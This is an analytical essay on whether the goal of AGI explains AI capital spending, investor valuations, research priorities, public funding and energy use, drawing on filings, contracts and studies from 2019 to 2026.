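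When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, it put in $1 billion and gained an important customer for its data centres, but little else besides the research and the goal of AGI. OpenAI wrote at the time that "the most obvious way to cover costs is to build a product", but that doing so would change its focus (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, which suggests it thought far larger returns were possible. It later advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

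Among today's large spenders, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has tied investment to superintelligence most directly. In September 2025 he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in building too slowly and being unprepared if superintelligence came early. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it can't justify its data centres mainly by pointing to customers who rent them. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, was more cautious, telling analysts in October 2026 that the spending would support "both our core business and emerging AI initiatives", as Stanciuc reports.

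Anthropic had to describe its plans to investors in detail before selling shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the founders' letter: "To build AI is to harness cognition itself". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Anyone who bought the shares was therefore paying for both a fast-growing software business and an attempt to automate AI research.

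The share price doesn't show how much investors paid for each. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% left after the direct costs of providing the service. Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so its revenue would have to grow by 50% to 60% every year. That is fast growth, but Apple already has revenue in the required range, with $416 billion in sales in its 2025 financial year. An investor could have accepted the valuation without believing in AGI, by expecting Anthropic to become as large a business as Apple.

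Investors who do want to bet on AGI don't need to think it likely. Suppose a company spends *C*, recovers *R* by selling AI products whether or not AGI arrives, and gains a further *V* if the spending makes it the winner of the race to AGI. The bet pays if the chance of winning is greater than

(*C* − *R*) / *V*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company spends $150 billion, recovers $90 billion from ordinary sales, and would gain $10 trillion by building AGI first. The unrecovered $60 billion is 0.6% of $10 trillion, so the company breaks even on average if it has a 0.6% chance of winning. If there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in time to matter, and five equally good companies are competing, each has a 2% chance. All five bets are then worth making, although AGI will probably not arrive in time and at least four of the companies will lose.

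Under the formula, sales of present products also greatly reduce the chance of winning that the company needs. It would need a 1.5% chance if it recovered nothing without AGI, but only 0.1% if it recovered $140 billion.

This reasoning can justify almost anything, because nobody can tell a 0.6% chance from a 0.06% chance, and the size of the prize is just as uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says one company is unlikely to take the whole market. Rivals with equally good systems would undercut each other, and most of the gains would go to customers. This is already happening on a small scale. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. If competition shrank the prize from $10 trillion to $500 billion, the company in the example would need a 12% chance of winning, so a 2% chance,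 more than enough before, would be far too low.

### A contract that ended with AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI went further than talk and wrote AGI into their contract. For years, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison traces how the terms changed:

| Date | What the two companies agreed |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft becomes the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies" |
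| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | AGI means systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent panel of experts has to verify it |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technology |

The $100 billion test has little to do with intelligence. A system that could match people at everything might fail it because competitors kept prices low, and a very successful advertising business might pass. But the test gave investors some protection, because OpenAI could not take the technology away until its systems could earn investors all the profits they were due. When the test became public, The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft had little reason to worry that OpenAI would reach the threshold soon.

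OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). The October 2025 agreement addressed this by adding a panel to verify AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI (OpenAI, 2025), but its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

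Six months later the companies removed the remaining condition. OpenAI (2026) announced that it will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a limit, however far its technology advances. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. That September, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", a remark that could have started a dispute over billions of dollars a year earlier. He pointed out that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as Siegler notes.

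The original version of the clause suggests that AGI was not Microsoft's main reason for investing, though people often cite the clause as proof that it was. Microsoft put in more than $13 billion under terms that would have ended its access to the technology just when that technology became most valuable. An investor who mainly wanted AGI would have been foolish to accept those terms. Microsoft was paying for what OpenAI could produce before reaching AGI and for a capped share of its profits. The clause affected how the companies divided the money and how long the payments lasted, but there is no sign that it determined how much they spent, since Microsoft still planned about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026 after the clause was removed.

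### Governments and the race

Fear that another country will build AGI first gives governments their own reason to fund it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. The recommendation explicitly makes AGI the goal, but the commission has no money to fund such a programme.

The programmes that the American government did launch had broader aims. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI called for American dominance in AI for the sake of prosperity and national security, and didn't mention AGI. The Genesis Mission, which he launched that November, directed the Energy Department to use federal data and supercomputers to build AI tools for scientific research. These stated purposes would make sense without AGI, though an official who signs such an order may well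 be thinking of it.

AI Now argues that governments also help in other ways. It accuses the Biden and Trump administrations of using investment, executive authority and a reluctance to regulate to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI. Hanna and Bender give the example of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend $500 billion on data centres. At its launch at the White House in January 2025, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". The promised money was private, though, and Trump's contribution was publicity and an offer to help with electricity supplies.

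Hanna and Bender also say that the promise of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Six weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many American states subsidise data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax, but the owners get this exemption whether or not they are trying to build AGI.

AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a warning. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. AI Now says that everyone now regards the programme as a failure, even by its own standards. It didn't produce the intelligent machines its planners promised, but it funded Carnegie Mellon University's early self-driving vans, so the money wasn't entirely wasted. Even adjusted for inflation, the programme cost less than Amazon,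 Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now spend in two days. If the pursuit of AGI is misdirecting money today, most of that money is private rather than public.

### Does the spending simply follow demand?

Companies may be building data centres because customers want to use AI, and Anthropic's accounts support this explanation. Its revenue grew 1,127% over the year, while its computing and infrastructure costs grew 382%, according to *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on its share filing. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. A company building far ahead of its needs would not have had to buy capacity at short notice.

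Even Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments looks less strange next to its sales. It has to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months, almost exactly a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It has to pay $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by more than half to cover that, and further to cover staff and other expenses, but it grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. Existing products could plausibly pay for the commitments due by the end of 2030. The other half falls due later, when nobody has a good idea of what AI companies will be selling.

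However, the demand is partly circular. Investors cover about half of OpenAI's costs, so some of the rent it pays for data centres comes from people who may be betting on AGI. A data centre owner such as Oracle could therefore be responding sensibly to a paying customer while its income still depended on the AGI goal. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is also circular, because OpenAI uses Nvidia's chips.

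It's also hard to separate the two motives, because a model that can do more of a person's job is both a better product and a step towards AGI. The best evidence would be a breakdown of how companies use their computing power. If they are mostly meeting demand, most of it should go to running models for customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development. This fits the AGI explanation well, but drug companies also spend heavily on research to develop products they can sell later. We would learn much more from a similar breakdown for 2026 from every leading company.

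Another test is how spending responds to news. Spending driven by the AGI goal should fall when AGI seems further off, even if sales hold up, while spending driven by demand should fall when sales disappoint. Sam Altman had cooled on the term AGI by August 2025, and the clause in OpenAI's contract ended in April 2026, yet the big companies' capital spending grew by 80%. So the spending did not depend on the term, though it may have depended on the hope behind it, since some companies began to talk about superintelligence instead.

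If AI companies' sales stall and they keep building faster anyway, demand for present products will be a poor explanation for their investment. That test may be coming. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Axios reported in June that some customers were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

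Differences between companies give limited evidence of whether the AGI goal steers investment. Microsoft sells computing power to other businesses, and it was the only one of the five big spenders whose operations brought in more cash in the third quarter than it spent on buildings and equipment. AI Now quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in 2025 that the real benchmark for AI was "the world growing at 10 percent". That is an economic goal, although growth that fast would be astonishing and might well require AGI. Meta sells little computing power and accounts for about a fifth of the $740 billion, and its chief executive has openly accepted the risk of overbuilding so as not to miss superintelligence.

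On this evidence, the AGI goal attracted OpenAI's early funding and the investment in companies with nothing to sell. It probably also increases Meta's spending and AI companies' research budgets. But sales growth explains much of the recent building by Anthropic and its suppliers. Critics are right that the goal steers money, but most of the $740 billion would still be spent without it. Nobody has the data to say what share depends on the goal.

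### What $740 billion has to earn

Whatever the motive, the spending has to pay for itself. Assume that everything the four companies buy in 2026 lasts five years, that investors want a 10% return, and that 60% of revenue is left after running costs such as electricity and staff. Repaying a fifth of $740 billion each year takes $148 billion, and 10% of the original sum is another $74 billion. The companies then need $222 billion a year after running costs, and therefore revenue of about

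$222 billion / 0.6 = $370 billion

a year. This is slightly too strict, because it keeps charging the 10% on money that the companies have already repaid. Charging it only on what they still owe lowers the figure to $325 billion. On the same basis, other assumptions about how long the assets last and how much revenue is left after running costs give these results:

| Assets last | Revenue needed a year if 40% is left | Revenue needed a year if 60% is left |
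|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $744 billion | $496 billion |
| 5 years | $488 billion | $325 billion |
| 10 years | $301 billion | $201 billion |

Chips may be out of date within five years, but buildings and power connections last for decades, so the $740 billion as a whole probably falls between the second and third rows.

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. That is a third of the $325 billion, and they pass only part of it to data centre owners. But the big companies also earn money from AI in other ways, such as selling it to their own cloud customers and using it to choose advertisements. 2026's spending could pay off if AI revenue tripled, and revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic has roughly tripled or better in the past year.

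But $325 billion pays for only one year's spending. If the companies spend $740 billion every year for five years, they will need about $1.6 trillion of additional revenue a year, roughly the total revenue of all four in 2025. And they plan to spend more. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026) reports a projection by the accounting firm PwC that the world could spend over $30 trillion on data centres by 2050. That averages about $1.2 trillion a year, which implies much slower growth than in 2026.

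### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay far more for assets than realistic future profits would justify. Fear of a bubble contributed to a sell-off on 30 October 2026, as did a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five biggest spenders spent more cash on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations generated. They increasingly borrow to cover the difference. Oracle expects to generate spare cash again in 2028, but the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the industry's spending may never pay off, as Stanciuc notes.

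Valuations are also sensitive to small changes in the business. PitchBook calculated that if less than 35% of Anthropic's revenue were left after direct costs, instead of 40% to 50%, a fair price for the company would be 70% to 81% lower. 정 reports that the market expected Anthropic to be worth about $1.5 trillion at its initial public offering, 50% more than the valuation PitchBook tested.

None of this settles whether there is a bubble, because revenue has been growing fast enough that even these prices could prove justified. It is also little evidence about AGI. Internet shares crashed in 2000, and the internet went on to change the economy roughly as its promoters had predicted. AGI could arrive in 2032 and most of its investors could still lose their money, if they bought the wrong company or if competition passed the gains to customers. Investors could also do well from AI that never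 becomes general.

Hopes for AGI could make a bubble last longer, though. Investors who buy shares for a company's expected sales will sell if sales disappoint for long enough, but those who buy for a small chance at $10 trillion can keep holding through bad results, because no quarterly report will show that the chance has fallen from 0.6% to 0.3%. This applies Salvaggio's point about vague goals to share prices. But there may not be many such investors. Axios expects most large institutions to hold shares in all the big AI companies, which requires no opinion about AGI.

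### When a good bet for investors is a bad one for everyone else

An investment can make money and still harm society, as can happen when companies race for a single prize. Suppose AGI would be worth $10 trillion to the company that builds it first, and the same amount to the world. If a rival is one year behind, the leader gains $10 trillion by staying ahead. The world gains only by getting AGI a year sooner, which is worth about $900 billion at a 10% annual discount rate. Companies will therefore spend far more to win than their winning is worth to the world.

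Companies also don't pay for all the harm they might cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Ortutay, 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks. But the law requires a company to tell investors about risks to their investment, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in. If a $150 billion project adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion, the expected damage is $100 billion, and shareholders consider almost none of it when they decide to invest.

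Even people who don't own AI shares can lose if the bet fails. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make loans more expensive for other businesses, and that a slump among technology companies could spread through the economy. More expensive loans would do harm even if the bet succeeds, because a factory or clinic that would have been worth building at a lower interest rate may never get built.

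Critics of AI spending tend to leave out a large effect in the other direction, which is that most of the benefit of a new technology goes to the people who use it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations since the Second World War. If AI is similar, investors could lose most of their money while the public gained many times what they had lost. When a lawyer pays $200 for a subscription that saves $2,000 worth of time, the other $1,800 never appears in the seller's revenue. Private investors may therefore spend too little on ordinary products from society's point of view, while the race for AGI pushes them to spend too much.

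## Does the AGI goal crowd out better uses of AI research?

The pursuit of AGI takes up researchers' time and university posts as well as investors' money. A scientist who spends five years on language models can't spend them on weather forecasting, and a university that hires three language-model specialists has three fewer posts for other researchers. The AGI goal could therefore do harm by crowding out better research, even if every investor made a profit.

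*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) makes the fullest academic case against the goal. Its 16 authors work at universities, nonprofits and companies including Google, and it appeared at one of the field's leading conferences. It is a position paper with no data of its own. It describes six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes all of them worse.

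### Six traps

People fall into the *illusion of consensus* when they use one word for different goals and assume that they agree. A reporter can write that a company is close to AGI without asking whether that means a machine that learns as people do or one that earns $100 billion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disagreement itself. Fairness researchers, for example, can argue openly about what "fairness" means because they know it has several incompatible mathematical definitions.

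Vague goals also lead to more bad science, because nobody can say what result would count as failure. One research team saw evidence of "imagination" in a model that linked objects in a picture to their wider context. Vagueness also makes it easier for researchers to find something interesting in an exploratory experiment and write it up as if they had set out to test it.

*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about values as purely technical. One example is "universal intelligence", a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It scores a machine by how well it achieves goals in every environment a computer could simulate, giving much more weight to simple environments. Nursing a patient counts for almost nothing because hospitals are complicated. Whether it should count for more is a value judgment that can't be settled mathematically.

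A *goal lottery* occurs when luck or incentives decide what a field aims for. Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring reputation and money, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that Chollet's ARC tests encourage this too. They also point out that the field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems. That example fits their case poorly, because industry went wrong there by pursuing a specific, practical goal. Expert systems were narrow programs, each with hand-written rules for one job, such as checking orders for computer parts.

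Eryk Salvaggio, one of the 16 authors, has warned governments about *generality debt*. In research, the term means relying on a system's flexibility to put off deciding who will use it and for what. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions it will face, which is hard to do when its makers advertise it as able to do anything.

The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, is excluding experts from other fields and the people AI affects from decisions about its goals. In 2015, for example, users found that image-recognition software had mistaken Black people for gorillas, and the problem was still occurring more than eight years later.

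The evidence for the six traps is uneven. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite documented product failures and large gaps in computing power as evidence of exclusion, and studies of leaked test questions as evidence against benchmark chasing. The disagreement about definitions is obvious. For value-neutrality and generality debt, they rely mostly on argument. None of this shows that pursuing AGI makes the problems worse. The gorilla error, for example, came from software that only labelled pictures, at a time when few companies talked about AGI. To test whether the goal matters, researchers would have to compare groups that pursue AGI with similar groups that don't, for example on how often others can reproduce their results.

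### Would a better definition be enough?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals much more specifically. The field should pursue many goals by many methods, and share computing power more evenly among them. More disciplines, and more of the people AI affects, should help choose the goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would drop AGI as a goal even if someone defined it well. They concede that some definitions are thoughtful, including the levels Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, and that they can't rule out one that avoids the traps. They object to the goal itself for three reasons. First, people like AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind a single vision, which conflicts with pursuing many specific ones. Second, the word has such strong associations that it will encourage hype however carefully someone defines it. Third, technology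 should aim to benefit people, and they think researchers pursuing AGI often lose sight of that.

The point about hype has held up well, since OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" without defining AGI, even though careful definitions had appeared in 2023 and 2025. The point about unity is weaker, because a field can pursue many goals while some of its members pursue AGI, just as medicine can include a few people looking for a universal flu vaccine. The concern would be more serious if most researchers had adopted the AGI goal, but only 23% of respondents in AAAI's survey prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI over an acceptable balance of risk and benefit.

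Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, suggests that people who expect everything to change "once we have AGI" should name the milestone they think will trigger the change, such as fully automated AI research or AI that is as adaptable as people. This would make claims about AGI much easier to test. It is also an easier suggestion to adopt, because nobody would have to give up a research programme.

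### Chollet's charge against OpenAI

François Chollet, who wants AGI, thinks hype has crowded out the research most likely to produce it. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", for two reasons. It had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and excitement about language models, which he called an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI, had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", so that everyone was working on variations of the same idea.

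He was right about secrecy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025, 80 of which came without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. Because of this secrecy, laboratories have to rediscover one another's results. That must waste some effort, but nobody has measured how many years it delays research.

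Later results count against his other reason. Within little more than two years, language models did well on his grid puzzles and nearly solved the harder games that followed. The fastest progress on Chollet's tests came from the kind of system he thought was misdirecting researchers. A more varied field might have made that progress even sooner, but a delay of five to ten years is hard to reconcile with how quickly language models then improved.

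Chollet would move money from language models to other routes to AGI, while Blili-Hamelin's group would move much of it to goals other than AGI. Evidence that research has become concentrated on language models therefore doesn't show that the AGI goal caused this.

### What researchers study

The best count of topics comes from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword through 2022. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of that year's papers.

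Language models took a much larger share of the papers, but most other work also grew. The conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so the number without a language-model keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Reinforcement learning papers, for example, increased from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

Research on some topics did shrink. Papers on neural machine translation at ACL, the main conference on language processing, peaked at 64 in 2019 and have since levelled off at a lower number. Work on older problems, such as deciding which meaning of an ambiguous word a writer intended, levelled off or declined. But we would expect this if language models had largely solved those problems, in which case continuing to work on them would be wasteful.

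*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of scientific papers and found that computer science papers had become more alike as the field converged on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in the health and life sciences, but much of the similarity there came from standard phrases about matters such as publishing. So there is some narrowing within computer science, but little sign that it has spread to other subjects.

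These counts don't show why people chose their topics. A paper on using a language model to search medical records has a language-model keyword but may have nothing to do with AGI. Researchers may also work on language models because they are the most useful new tool in decades.

### Who has the chips and the graduates

Computing power is much more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that companies owned less than 40% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four AI training chips at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting more. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, 87 came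 from industry and one from academia.

The public sector's share can shrink while the amount it owns grows. If total performance had only doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, it would have grown 64-fold, and the public sector's 15% would be 16 times what it owned at the start. Companies also bought most of these chips with money that would never have gone to universities. They may have harmed academic research mainly by bidding up the price of chips and making it harder for researchers with small budgets to do work that gets noticed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers by researchers with more computing power tended to receive more citations, though this doesn't prove that the computing power was the cause.

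Academics still wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Part of that drop may reflect the secrecy Chollet complained about, since research that companies don't publish can't be cited.

The number of new AI PhDs joining companies may have stopped growing. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) reports that the share who took jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. Boston's *AI in Academia* reports newer data that put the share at 77% in 2022 and 62.75% in 2024. Over those two years, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22%, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). For every 100 graduates in 2022, there were therefore 122 in 2024, and about 77 joined companies in each year (122 × 62.75% ≈ 77). The additional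 graduates went to universities. If the AGI race were drawing talent away from universities, the number joining companies should have risen in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Public research budgets

Crowding out would matter most in public grants, because governments pay for research that companies won't. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, had about the same budget in the 2025 financial year as the year before. But Allen and Taufer report that it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. More of the money went to fewer, larger projects.

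In March 2026 the Energy Department offered $293 million for AI in science under the Genesis Mission and gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase. Such a short deadline favours universities that already have a team and the staff to write proposals. Allen and Taufer suspect that researchers increasingly study what is fundable instead of what they think matters most, but they present this as a question to investigate, not a finding.

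Under the White House's budget request for 2026, other sciences would have lost NSF funding because the administration wanted to spend less on science, not because AI was crowding them out. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the request would have cut the NSF by 55.8% but held funding for AI and quantum computing level. AI's share of the agency's budget would have risen from about 7% to about 17%, but NSF figures show that AI funding would have grown only from $636 million in 2024 to $655 million. Eliminating all of it would have offset about an eighth of the proposed cut.

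Congress largely rejected those cuts, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). For 2027 the president asked for a 54% cut to the NSF, and Research & Development World reports that a House bill would cut 20%. Scientific American describes something closer to crowding out. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science, taken from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding fell. If that money replaces ordinary grants, biologists and astronomers will lose funding. But the money is for using AI in science, which many critics of AGI would prefer.

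Governments could also pay for alternatives to today's AI. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI has already gone through several dominant approaches, and that federal money supported new ones long before anybody knew which would succeed. It suggests six candidates for the next dominant approach, including chips that imitate neurons and use far less power, robots that learn from physical experience, and systems designed from the start to work with people. Companies have since begun using others, such as teams of cooperating agents, with language models.

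Most of these ideas will probably fail, but exploring them is cheap. One percent of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 is $7.4 billion, 11 times what the NSF requested for AI. By funding these ideas, a government could therefore correct much of the field's lack of variety without persuading any company to abandon AGI.

### Narrow systems against general ones

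Critics of AGI often say that specialised systems, each built for one important problem, would do more good for less money. Three well-known examples allow a rough comparison. DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which predicts the weather up to ten days ahead. The financial data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model trained heavily on financial documents.

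| System | Computing for training | Result | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | About 17,000 chip-hours | About as accurate as laboratory experiments for two thirds of the proteins in a blind test | Free predictions for more than 200 million proteins |
| GraphCast (2023) | About 22,000 chip-hours | Beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of measures | Weather agencies built similar systems |
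| BloombergGPT (2023) | Budget of 1.3 million chip-hours | 43% on a test of questions about company reports; GPT-4 scored 76% | Little, because Bloomberg kept the model private |

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which can take months or years to find in a laboratory, and its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. At the prices Google then charged customers, the computing for AlphaFold's final training run would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, whereas OpenAI said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Those figures leave out salaries and failed attempts, but including them couldn't plausibly close the gap. A language model working alone can't match AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes, so an AI agent that needs a prediction should run AlphaFold.

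BloombergGPT, a specialised system, did much worse on that test than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same month and had not designed for finance. Bloomberg spent a few million dollars on computing for its model. GPT-4 cost far more to train, but OpenAI could spread that cost over millions of customers, and a bank could use it for a few cents a question.

The difference lies mainly in the problems. Protein shapes and the weather come with large, clean datasets and a clear measure of success. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over half a century. Replacing them would cost $17 billion at a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, so AlphaFold was cheap only because that work had already been done, mostly with public money. Most work has no such dataset, and answering questions about company reports requires broad knowledge of language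 and business, which a general model already has.

The number of problems also matters. If a general-purpose model costs *G* to develop and a specialised system costs *F*, the general model is cheaper overall once it can do more than

*G* / *F*

jobs well enough. If *G* is $5 billion and *F* is $5 million, that takes 1,000 jobs. Nobody would have spent $5 million on a system for reading the letters of Napoleon's generals, but a general-purpose model could do it for almost nothing extra.

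Each kind of research has also helped the other. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on the narrow problem of translation. AlphaFold then borrowed ideas from the transformer. DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, exists to build AGI and attracted investors and scientists partly because of that goal, so we might not have AlphaFold if DeepMind had never pursued AGI.

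The shortage of chips at universities supports the critics' case better than the AGI goal itself does. AlphaFold trained on 64 chips for about 11 days. An academic with four similar chips would need about six months for the same run and have to start again after every mistake. Modest public spending on shared computers could help this kind of work a lot, whatever the companies do.

### Energy and the climate

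Hattiangadi and colleagues think that imminent AGI is a fantasy and that the race to build AGI endangers the climate. They report that AI is expected to reach 3% of global energy consumption by 2030, and that fossil fuels will supply most of the additional demand. Citing a United Nations report from October 2026, they write that warming will exceed 1.5°C and could reach 2.8°C by the end of the century. They add that the world has to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before 2030 to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. Even if AGI could solve the climate crisis, they see little reason to expect it to arrive in time.

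The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that all data centres, including those not used for AI, would use just under 3% of the world's *electricity* in 2030. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use, so this would be about 0.6% of all energy. The agency also expected renewables to meet about half of the growth in data centres' demand.

In the same projection, data centres' annual emissions rise from about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 to about 320 million in 2030. To meet the target, the world needs to cut its annual greenhouse gas emissions of roughly 57 billion tonnes by 18%, or about 10 billion tonnes. The extra 140 million tonnes from data centres would make the required cut about 1.4% larger, which makes the target harder to meet but does not determine whether the world meets it.

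The projection may be too low, because companies have since greatly expanded their building plans. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. If they ran at full power all year, they would use a little under 1% of the world's electricity. Training a single model has a much smaller effect. Stanford HAI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 produced 72,816 tonnes of emissions, about as much as 5,000 Americans produce in a year.

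The American government estimated in 2023 that each tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of harm, so 320 million tonnes cause about $61 billion of damage a year. Even if the true emissions were twice as high, the damage would be about a sixth of the $740 billion that the four biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026. It should still count against AI, because most data centre owners don't pay for it, as they would under a carbon tax.

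Supporters of AI reply that it can also reduce emissions. The International Energy Agency estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, such as running power grids and factories more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. These applications do not require AGI. The cut would be several times larger than data centres' emissions, but the agency warned that nothing guarantees such wide use.

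Eric Schmidt's argument that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change is much weaker. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear reactors already exist. AGI might design a better battery, but the slow part is building these technologies, getting planning permission for the power lines that connect them to the grid, and persuading voters to accept them.

### The wrong target, even if AGI is possible

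This last point applies well beyond the climate, and in 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it a general case against organizing research and policy around AGI. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* grants that some near-future system might meet several definitions of AGI, so their argument does not depend on AGI being unrealistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The explosion was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss it and it changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Whether a system meets the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, for example, depends on society as well as on the system. An AI can't replace a medical researcher if nobody allows it to run experiments on patients, however clever it is. They conclude that businesses and governments should change nothing when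 a company declares that it has achieved AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put more effort into diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Companies need trained staff, new ways of working and products that suit their industry, and these changes took decades for electricity and computers. By the same reasoning, a race with China to build AGI first looks misguided. In 2025 Chinese models were at most six to twelve months behind American ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought America's real advantage was its wider use of cloud computing and better-trained workforce.

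They admit one important exception, which is that AI could have sudden effects if it begins to improve itself without limit. They want early warning of this. The exception looks more important now than it did in 2025, because METR has since found that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Even so, the milestone to watch for would be automated AI research, as Toner suggests, rather than AGI.

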